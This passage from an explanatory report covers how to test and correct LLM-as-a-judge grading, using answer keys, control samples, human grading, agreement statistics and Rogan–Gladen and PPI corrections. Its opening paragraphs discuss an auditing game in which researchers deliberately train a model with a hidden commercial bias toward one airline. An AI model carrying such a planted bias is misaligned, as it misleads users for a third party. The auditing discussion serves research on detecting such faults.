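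The matching rule again needs care, because if the judge accepts vague answers, an auditor can score well by listing common faults. "The model favours one airline when users discuss travel" clearly matches, but "the model may have commercial biases" would fit many models. The rule could require a report to name both the behaviour and its trigger, and limit the number of guesses.

This kind of key describes what the researchers intended to train, and the model may differ. The training may have failed, leaving the model no more likely to mention the airline than before. Or it may have taught something broader, such as favouring any company that appears often in the training text. Before using the key, the researchers should confirm that the behaviour appears in ordinary travel conversations and not in unrelated ones. Even then, the key may be incomplete, because the model may have other faults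 that nobody planted. An auditor could correctly report one of these, so the judge should set aside findings that aren't in the key for a person to check instead of marking them wrong.

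## How do you test a judge with control samples?

A judge can misgrade answers even with a sound key and a written matching rule. You can check it with control samples, which are answers whose correct grade you already know. The judge should accept the positive controls and reject the negative ones. Laboratories check an instrument that measures lead in water the same way, by testing it on pure water and on water with a known amount of lead.

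A test needs both positive and negative controls, because a judge that rejects everything gets every negative control right. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which shares its name with the 2025 benchmark for judges, AI agents wrote programs to check solutions to tasks. In all 36 configurations, the programs accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejects that the researchers analysed came from programs that rejected every case in their task. Some agents had tested their programs without confirming that the programs would accept anything.

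Judges can be too lenient or too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, cites one model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. Another grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers created the wrong answers in the second test by artificially corrupting text, so the 2.0% may not hold for models' real mistakes.

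### Which controls to include

The table lists the main types. The examples use the World Cup question, whose key is "Wout Weghorst", unless the table gives another key.

| Control | Example | Right grade | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key verbatim | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | The judge isn't comparing the answer with the key, or a program misreads the judge's output |
| Paraphrase | "Weghorst got both Dutch goals" | Correct | The judge depends on matching words |
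| Equivalent form | "1.28 km" for the key "1,280 m" | Correct | The judge can't do the conversion, or the rule doesn't ask for it |
| Key in a long answer | A page about the match that names Weghorst as the scorer and also mentions van Dijk | Correct | The judge compares the wrong part of the answer |
| Plausible error | "Memphis Depay" | Incorrect | The judge relies on its own knowledge, or accepts near misses |
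| Answer to another question | "San Francisco" | Incorrect | The judge hardly uses the question or the key |
| Hedged list | "Weghorst, Depay or van Dijk" | Incorrect | The judge accepts any answer that contains the key |
| Empty or generic reply | A blank, or "Sure" | Incorrect | The judge may be grading the key instead of the answer |
| Swapped key | "Memphis Depay", with the key changed to "Memphis Depay" | Correct | The judge overrules the key, or never received it |

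Judges can fail even simple controls such as verbatim keys and generic replies. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues gave their trivia judges four dummy answers to each question: the key itself, "Yes", "Sure", and the question repeated. The judges handled the repeated question well, but some accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" replies, and some rejected answers identical to the key. Llama 2 70B made many of these errors even though it agreed with people fairly well on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an unrelated reply may grade one of the reference answers instead, which is always correct, but they didn't test this explanation. Later work, including *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that some newer judges also pass replies that contain no answer, while others rarely do.

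Plausible errors are usually the most important negative controls, because they resemble what a candidate writes when it is wrong. A person can invent some of them, but real mistakes are better. The candidate's wrong answers test whether the judge can catch the errors it will have to grade. The judge's own wrong answers, collected by having it answer the questions without the key, are a harder test because it has already given them as correct.

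The controls should cover several kinds of error. Thakur and colleagues classified the mistakes in 900 answers from a small Llama 2 model and counted how often two of the best judges rejected each kind. In their example, the task is to name the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the key is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I".

| Error | Example | GPT-4 Turbo rejected | Llama 3 70B rejected |
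|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" | 33.9% | 23.3% |

If the controls had contained only wrong names, both judges would have looked nearly perfect. They accepted most of the answers that weren't specific enough. (Answers with too many or too few names were rare, so those percentages rest on few cases.)

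You can find where a judge starts to fail by damaging a good answer step by step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) did this for a judge that scores how readable and complete a model's reasoning is. The researchers started with a chemistry solution that a person had confirmed deserved full marks, removed more and more of the derivation until only a stated intention to solve the problem was left, and checked whether the scores fell as expected. For an answer key of "14 March 1879", the damaged versions could be "March 1879", "1879" and "the nineteenth century". The matching rule determines which of these the judge should accept.

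Model judges can miss small omissions. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a proof had to cite a rule that two facts together imply a third. One candidate proof cited the two facts but not the rule, so its conclusion didn't follow. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

The right grade for a reply that lists several answers depends on how many correct answers the question has. "Weghorst, Depay or van Dijk" is wrong under most rules because the question has one answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also uses questions with several correct answers. For these, a list passes if every item is correct, even if some answers are missing, but one wrong item makes the whole reply incorrect. A test for such questions therefore needs incomplete but correct lists as positive controls and lists with one wrong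 item as negative controls.

Swapped-key controls show whether the judge uses the key. If the grade never changes with the key, the first thing to check is whether the program puts the key into the prompt. This fault is easy to miss because a judge without a key still returns believable grades. If the prompt does contain the key, the judge is probably grading against its own answer instead, as Lee and colleagues found when they swapped in implausible keys. These controls are best counted separately, because the right grade for them depends on a false key.

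### How to run the test

1. Choose questions at random from the benchmark and check their keys. A wrong key would make a good judge look bad.
2. Write down the matching rule, then write the controls. Have a second person grade them by the rule without seeing the intended grades. If the two people disagree about a control, rewrite it, clarify the rule or drop the control.
3. Set half the controls of each type aside.
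4. Mix the other half with real answers in random order, and grade everything with the same judge, prompt, settings and software.
5. Count the accepted answers separately for each type of control.
6. Read every failure. If it leads to a change in the prompt or the rule, run the new version on the controls set aside in step 3.

The controls should go through the same software as the real answers, because some errors arise outside the judge. For example, a program that searches the judge's output for the word "correct" will also find it in "incorrect", so it will accept every answer. The empty replies will reveal this fault, which the verbatim controls can't do because they should be accepted anyway.

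### An example with 300 controls

Suppose a team has run 300 controls, with these invented results.

| Control | Number | Accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: key verbatim | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Positive: paraphrase | 40 | 38 | 5% |
| Positive: equivalent form | 40 | 34 | 15% |
| Negative: plausible error | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Negative: answer to another question | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Negative: hedged list | 30 | 6 | 20% |
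| Negative: empty reply | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The judge graded 277 of the 300 controls (92%) correctly. It accepted 15 of the 180 negative controls, a pooled false-accept rate of 8.3%. But half of the negative controls were answers to other questions or empty replies, and the judge rejected all of those. It accepted 15% of the plausible errors, which matter most.

The pooled rate depends on how many easy controls the team wrote. Adding 120 more controls that answer other questions would probably lower it to 15 out of 300, or 5%, with no change in the judge. A real candidate produces a different mix of wrong answers. If 85 of its 100 wrong answers are plausible errors, 10 are hedged lists and 5 are empty, this judge will accept about 0.15 × 85 + 0.20 × 10, or 15 of them, compared with 8 at the pooled rate.

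The separate rates also suggest what to fix. Six of the eight rejected positives are equivalent forms. If the judge failed to convert units, an extra line in the prompt may be enough, but if it couldn't simplify an expression, the team may need a stronger judge or a program for those questions. The team also needs a rule about contradictory answers to address the accepted lists. The nine plausible errors need closer reading. If most are mistakes the judge itself makes when answering the questions, it is probably grading by its own knowledge. If they are answers such as 1,270 m for a key of 1,280 m, the rule may lack a numerical tolerance.

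Thakur and colleagues summarize a judge's errors with two numbers. They assume that the judge gives the right grade with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and that in the remaining cases it marks the answer correct with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whatever the answer is. It follows that

false-accept rate = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

false-reject rate = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>).

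A P<sub>+</sub> above 0.5 means the judge is lenient. For GPT-4 Turbo, P<sub>c</sub> was 0.87 and P<sub>+</sub> was 0.69, which gives a false-accept rate of 9% and a false-reject rate of 4%. For Llama 2 70B, P<sub>c</sub> was 0.66 and P<sub>+</sub> was 0.99, which gives a false-accept rate of 34% and a false-reject rate of 0.3%.

The two error rates add up to 1 − P<sub>c</sub>, so control samples give both P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>+</sub>. In the example, the pooled rates are 8.3% and 6.7%, so P<sub>c</sub> is 0.85 and P<sub>+</sub> is 0.56, and the judge looks almost even-handed. With plausible errors as the only negative controls, the rates are 15% and 6.7%, and P<sub>+</sub> rises to 0.69. The choice of controls therefore affects both how lenient and how accurate a judge seems.

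### How many controls are enough?

The judge accepted none of the 30 empty replies, but it might still accept one in the future. If its true error rate on such replies is p and the controls are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n controls is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

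n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a judge makes no errors on n controls, its error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The limit is 10% for the 30 empty replies, 7.5% for the 40 verbatim keys, and 5% for the 60 answers to other questions. To show that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of plausible errors, a team would need to test it on 300 plausible errors with no failures, which is as many controls as the example uses in total.

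When there are some failures, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. Nine failures out of 60 plausible errors could mean a true rate from about 8% to 26%, and six out of 30 hedged lists could mean about 10% to 37%. The team therefore can't conclude that hedged lists are harder for this judge than plausible errors. With 200 plausible errors and the same 15% failure rate, the range would narrow to about 11% to 21%. It makes sense to spend most of the effort on the difficult types, since a few verbatim keys are enough to detect a serious fault in the software.

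These calculations assume that each control adds new information. Sixty controls based on five questions provide less information than sixty based on sixty questions, because the judge may fail repeatedly for the same reason. Grading one control ten times shows how consistent the judge is, but it doesn't replace grading ten different controls.

### Why people must also grade real answers

People write controls for the failures they can think of, but real answers contain others. For some real answers, a simple program can check the judge's grades. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of Korean mathematics exam questions, used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it the answer key. Two-thirds of the main questions had whole-number answers, which a program can compare exactly with the key. The program and the judge agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. The judge was too lenient on 351 and too strict on 132.

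The researchers conclude that the judge was not systematically lenient or strict. Both kinds of error were very rare, but lenient errors were more than twice as common as strict ones. The comparison also left out about a quarter of the answers to these questions because the program couldn't find a final answer in them, and those may well be the hardest for a judge too.

For everything else, people have to grade a sample. They should see the question, the key and the matching rule, but not the judge's grade or the candidate's name. Someone who knows that the judge accepted an answer may look less carefully for mistakes. The sample should be random and cover every candidate and question type. In *Why Don't You Know?*, a person graded 50 answers for each combination of candidate and question type, and the judge agreed with that person 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the question type.

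High agreement in a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models use long texts, a person graded 60 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's grades and agreed with the judge on 59. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 8%. The result also doesn't show how well the judge catches wrong answers unless many of the 60 were wrong.

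The direction of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on Korean fire-safety law in *Beyond Case Law*. GPT-4o graded its own answers against official answers from the National Fire Agency, and two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's answers. The table shows shares of all the answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
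| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge, a model grading its own answers against the key, agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. It was too strict, falsely rejecting 10.8% of all answers and falsely accepting only 0.9%. Since people marked 72% of the answers correct, the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 out of 72) and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9 out of 28). This gave the candidate a score of 62.1%, almost 10 points below the human figure.

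In many of the false rejects, the judge penalized an answer for giving more detail than the short official answer. The false accepts tended to be general answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of a ministry. Positive controls made only from keys and paraphrases wouldn't have revealed the problem with detailed answers.

In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) found an even less predictable error. LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can recall details from earlier conversations. GPT-6.1 Terra, as the judge, graded 877 replies against reference answers. Two people independently graded a random sample of 100 of those replies, with "unsure" as an option, and then discussed the ones they had graded differently. They didn't see the judge's grades at either stage.

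The human graders' final grades matched the judge's on 92 of the 99 replies where both were definite. Five of the seven disagreements came from one question. In each of these replies, the model said it had found nothing relevant in the conversations and gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The judge accepted the replies because they contained the answer, while the human graders rejected them because the model had given little sign of recalling anything.

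Few people would think to write such a control in advance, but anyone can add one now. If the key is "two months", the control could be "I can't find this in our conversations, but beginners often practise for two months or so." The matching rule should also cover how to grade this answer, because a judge following a literal rule could reasonably accept it.

The same study shows why the sample has to be random. The human graders also graded replies that the researchers had selected because the automated grade was unresolved or the reply had a large effect on the results. Of these, 21 had definite grades and were outside the random sample, and the graders agreed with the judge on only 14 of them. Such cases are useful for finding faults, but their agreement rate is a poor estimate of the rate for other replies.

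### How closely can a judge agree with people?

People misgrade answers too, so you can't expect a judge to match them every time. In the LongMemEval study, the two people agreed with each other on 92.7% of the random sample before their discussion. The judge agreed with one of them on 92.9% and with the other on 90.6%, so it agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other.

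In a simple model, two people each misgrade a share e of the answers, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². For agreement of 92.7%, e is about 3.8%. A judge that never made a mistake would then agree with either person 96.2% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but once it matches their level of agreement, people's errors account for a large part of the remaining disagreement. More grading by the same people then can't show clearly whether one judge is better than another.

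The model assumes that people's errors are unrelated. If both people misread the rule in the same way, they will agree on the wrong grade, and a more accurate judge will look worse. Having people discuss their disagreements before they see the judge's grades removes some careless mistakes, but not mistakes they share.

How often people agree on grades varies a lot with the task. On Thakur and colleagues' trivia answers, human graders agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) graded solutions to detective stories from 0 to 3. Five people gave exactly the same grade as each other 88.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1, with the best of five prompts, matched people 87.4% of the time. That would be poor for trivia, but here it is close to the agreement between people. However, the experimenters wrote the test answers themselves, so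 the result doesn't show how the judge would do on real answers.

### Why some controls must stay unused

If a team changes the prompt after each failure, the judge will eventually grade every control correctly. Suppose the team in the example adds a rule about hedged lists, using some of the six failures as illustrations, and the judge then rejects all 30. This may only show that the prompt now covers those 30 lists. The lists set aside earlier are a fairer test. The team also needs to rerun the positive controls, because the new rule could make the judge reject correct long answers that mention other names.

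Choosing among prompts causes a milder form of the same problem. In the detective study, the grades from the five prompts matched human grades between 85.2% and 87.4% of the time. Leelawat and Griffin chose the best prompt using the same answers they used to report its agreement, so some of its lead is probably luck. The effect can't be large, because the prompts differed so little.

Automatic tuning tries many more versions of the judge's prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up judges for essays, biology questions and other open-ended tasks. A single clear rubric worked best. Methods that rewrote the prompt automatically did worse, often because they overfitted it to artificial examples. Dev and colleagues advise developers to compare a judge with experts in the field before using it. Zhou kept the exact-match audit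 out of training for a similar reason.

*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check a judge on held-out cases. The paper studies the lists of questions that specialists want answered before they advise on a patient. The judge, OpenAI's o3, decided whether each item on an expert's list had an equivalent on a model's list, such as "TSH" for "thyroid function tests". Three physicians reviewed the judge's matches on 40 lists, and the researchers used the results to choose o3 over GPT-4.1 and revise the prompt. On 20 further lists, the physicians fully agreed with 94.1% of the final version's matches, partly agreed with 4.6% and disagreed with 1.3%.

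The judge was also right about 55 of the 56 items it had left unmatched. The researchers checked those separately because a strict judge could have made few bad matches just by making few matches. One weakness is that the physicians reviewed decisions the judge had already made, and people may be more likely to agree with a match they are shown than to find it themselves.

### When to repeat the test

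A new judge model needs its own test, even if it is better in general than the old one. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 2,634 answers with the same key and agreed on 97.6% of them. Gemini was more lenient in 56 of the 62 disagreements, so replacing Grok with Gemini would have raised the overall score from 56.6% to 58.5%. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right, so that would have to be checked with control samples or human graders.

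The change was larger in the LongMemEval study. The candidate, Qwen3 14B, first graded its own replies against the rubrics. When the researchers regraded the replies with GPT-6.1 Terra, 94 of the 872 definite grades changed, 84 of them from incorrect to correct.

When two judges grade the same controls, the ones they grade differently show whether one judge is more lenient. If the judges were equally lenient, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Five disagreements would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. A split of 56 to 6 is much less likely to occur by chance.

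Changing the prompt can help one judge and harm another. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, from a short request to a page of guidelines with examples. The best judges improved slightly with more guidance, while the weaker ones agreed less with people when the instructions were longer. They also changed the order of the acceptable answers in the key, which shouldn't affect the grade, but most of the smaller judges were sensitive to it. Reordering the key is another easy control for benchmarks that list several acceptable answers.

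A new candidate may need a new test even if the judge and the prompt stay the same, because it may write longer answers, hedge more or make different mistakes. In the trivia study, Gemma 2B gave some candidates higher scores than people did and others much lower ones, so its error on one candidate didn't predict its error on another. The old controls can still be used to check that the judge hasn't changed, but the test for a new candidate should include real wrong answers from that candidate, and people should grade a fresh sample of its output.

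Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it helps to include a few dozen controls in every grading run and compare the results with those from earlier runs. It also helps to save the exact prompt, the model version and the judge's full output. The original LongMemEval grades included four "correct" marks for replies in which the model explicitly hadn't answered. The grading records were missing, so Knight and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judge had made a mistake or the grades had been attached to the wrong replies.

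## How do you correct a score for the judge's errors?

If you know how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, you can estimate the true accuracy from its score. The method comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in 1978 how to use a screening test that makes mistakes to estimate the share of people who have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to model judges.

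### From the judged score to the true accuracy

Let θ be the candidate's true accuracy and p the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a candidate's answers are correct, this judge accepts 60% of all the answers (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). The table compares this judge with a much better one, the kind an answer key can make possible.

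| True accuracy | Judged score (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) | Judged score (sensitivity 0.97, specificity 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 49.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 84% | 87.5% |

The first judge scores candidates too high when their true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. At 75%, its errors cancel, because it wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%. It also shrinks the differences between candidates, so two with true accuracies of 50% and 90% get scores 24 points apart instead of 40.

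Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For a judged score of 60%, the corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. For the better judge, the correction is at most 3 points.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Since the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies any error in the other numbers. The judge in this report's first worked example accepted 88 of 90 correct answers and 8 of 10 wrong ones, so its J is 0.18. If chance moves the score it gives by 1 point, the corrected accuracy moves by more than 5 points.

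The formula can also return impossible values. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 should accept at least 30% of any large set of answers, so a score of 25% gives a negative accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews were similar. Its judge had a specificity of 91/94, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the judge found fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

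In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge screened the work of AI agents that handle transactions. It reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. When a judge reports no defects, the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are, so it couldn't recover any of the 23.

With three grades, as in SimpleQA, two error rates are not enough. Lee and colleagues extend the correction by using a table that shows, for answers with each true grade, how often the judge gives each of the three grades. Filling in the table takes more human grading, especially if one grade is rare.

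### How certain is the corrected score?

Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. You estimate them from a calibration set, which consists of real answers that both people and the judge have graded. The corrected score is therefore uncertain for two reasons: the judge graded a limited number of answers, and people graded a limited number of the answers used to measure its errors. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one variance:

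variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m<sub>1</sub>] / J².

Here n is the number of answers in the test set, which only the judge has graded, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. (Their full method also makes small adjustments for small samples.)

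Suppose the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00275, which means the corrected accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

If you ignored the judge's errors, you would report 60%, give or take 3 points. That interval is much narrower, but it doesn't contain the true accuracy of 50%. Having the judge grade a million answers would hardly reduce the corrected score's uncertainty. It would remove the first term, but the other two would still leave an uncertainty of about 9 points.

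### How many answers should people grade?

Lee and colleagues say that you need about 200 calibration answers, half of them correct and half wrong, to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Their example uses the same judge with an unlimited test set and a judged score of 30%.

That example is unusually favourable because its 30% score is what this judge would give if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval has no lower half. Even so, the published code gives an interval about 13 points wide with 200 answers, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 360. For a judged score of 60%, the variance formula gives about 640 answers for the same 10-point width. The better judge in the table would need only about 40 at a similar true accuracy, although error rates that low are hard to confirm with so few answers.

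The best division between correct and wrong answers depends on the candidate. If 90% of its answers are correct, an error in the estimated sensitivity affects nine times as many answers as an error in the specificity. When both rates are close to 1, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately

m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub> = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

They suggest first grading about 10 answers of each type to get rough error rates. For the better judge and a judged score of 87.5%, the formula splits 200 calibration answers into about 179 correct and 21 wrong. A random sample of 200 answers from that candidate would contain about 180 correct and 20 wrong, so choosing the mix gains little in this case.

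Looking for more wrong answers among those the judge rejected would make its specificity seem to be 100%, because the judge has caught all of them. The choice of answers must not depend on the judge's grade unless the calculation accounts for it.

### Is the judge worth using at all?

People who can grade 200 answers to calibrate the judge could instead use those grades to estimate the candidate's accuracy directly. If the candidate's true accuracy is 50%, the direct estimate has an uncertainty of about 7 points. With the judge that has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the corrected estimate has an uncertainty of about 9 points even with an unlimited test set, so using that judge makes the estimate worse. With the better judge, the uncertainty is about 2 points.

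Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected score is more precise than human grades alone, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are about 0.85 or lower, the corrected score is never more precise, whatever the true accuracy. At 0.9, it is more precise only when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. At 0.97, the range is about 3% to 97%.

They also measured seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. None was good enough to beat human grades alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. Both tests concern preferences, and a judge that compares short answers with a key usually makes fewer errors.

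Correction can even put candidates in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on the Arena data 100 times, each time using a different random tenth of the data for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never matched the human ranking, while the corrected scores matched it 37% of the time. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores matched it 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%. The raw ranking was already good, and the small calibration sets added noise. With 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected scores matched the human ranking 75% of the time and the raw scores 61%.

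### Do the error rates apply to another candidate?

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every candidate, a team can measure them once and use the Rogan–Gladen estimate to correct every score, even when the candidates differ greatly in accuracy. But Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these error rates often change with the candidate. The judge may share more mistakes with one candidate than with another, or grade one writing style more accurately.

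Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. A third of the questions served for calibration and the rest as the test. Since these were multiple-choice questions, the key showed which answers were correct without any human grading. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the error rates were:

| Candidate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
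| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler corrected both candidates' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, as a team might if it had calibrated its judge on an older model and was now testing a new one. The next table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected results.

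| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judged scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each candidate's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

Gemma was the better model on biology, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the correction more than doubled the error. When the same judge error rates are used for both candidates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so a difference in the wrong direction grows. The interval doesn't reflect this problem because its calculation assumes the shared rates are right. Using each candidate's own rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

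Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each candidate and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. On biology, the interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which was a clear warning. On mathematics, it included zero, yet the corrected scores still showed a lead for Qwen that didn't exist. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't make it safe to use the same error rates for every candidate, especially when the candidates are nearly equal.

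The judges in this study had no answer key. They saw the question and the candidate's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. If a judge rejected poor reasoning when the removed letter was correct, that counted as an error, even though the judge may have followed its instructions. This could explain some of the low values of J.

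An answer key should reduce how much the correction magnifies errors. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge's balanced accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.84 with the key and 0.29 without the key or any source material. The correction would multiply an error in the difference between two candidates' scores by about 1.2 with the key and 3.4 with neither.

But even a good judge with a key can distort a close comparison. Suppose two candidates are both right 90% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.98 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.97 for the first candidate but 0.92 for the second, because the second gives long answers and the judge sometimes rejects correct ones for their extra detail, as GPT-4o did with the fire-safety questions. If a team corrects both scores with the first candidate's error rates, it will report 90% for the first and 85.3% for the second, although they are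 equally accurate.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and combining the results. This helps only if the team has identified the feature that affects the judge.

### Using labels from each candidate

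Another approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the candidate's own answers, and the judge grades the same sample. The difference between their scores on the sample is the judge's average error for this candidate, and subtracting it from the judged score on the test set gives the estimate:

θ = p − (share of the sample the judge accepts − share people accept).

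Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers. On another 200 answers from the same candidate, it accepts 61% and people accept 51%. The judge's score is 10 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 answers is 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

θ = share of the sample people accept + λ × (p − share of the sample the judge accepts).

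The weight λ sets how much the judge's grades count. At 0, the estimate uses only the human grades, and at 1 it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, λ is about 0.52 here, and the estimate is 50.5%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human grades instead of magnifying the judge's errors.

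*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even ordinary PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the published variance formulas to a candidate with a true accuracy of 50%, using 1,000 answers graded only by the judge and 200 graded by both the judge and people.

| Method | Uncertainty (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) | Uncertainty (sensitivity 0.97, specificity 0.98) |
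|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points | ±3.4 points |

With the good judge, all three corrections are much more precise than human grades alone. The choice of method matters a lot with the poor judge, and even the best method improves only slightly on the human grades.

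Chen and colleagues found larger differences on real Chatbot Arena votes, with calibration samples of only about 40 to 50 votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 96 points wide leaves the win rate almost unknown. GPT-5.2's estimated J was 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3 235B. Both estimates are rough because the samples are so small, but the difference between them is another reason not to assume that one pair of error rates fits every candidate.

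In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Because the judge was so poor, PPI++ relied mainly on the calibration questions, which probably happened to suit Gemma better than the test questions did. On mathematics, it put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

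PPI's correction is only valid for answers like those in the sample. Suppose a team measures the 10-point error above on a candidate that is right 50% of the time, then tests one that is right 90% of the time. The judge gives the second candidate 84%, and subtracting 10 points lowers this to 74%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly return 90% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen when the calibration and test answers differ in accuracy.

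The two methods therefore depend on different assumptions, and the choice between them depends largely on how many human grades you can collect. For ten candidates, PPI with 200 human grades each requires 2,000 grades, while Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates requires 200. PPI++ can't be adapted to avoid the extra grading. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses another candidate's labels, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

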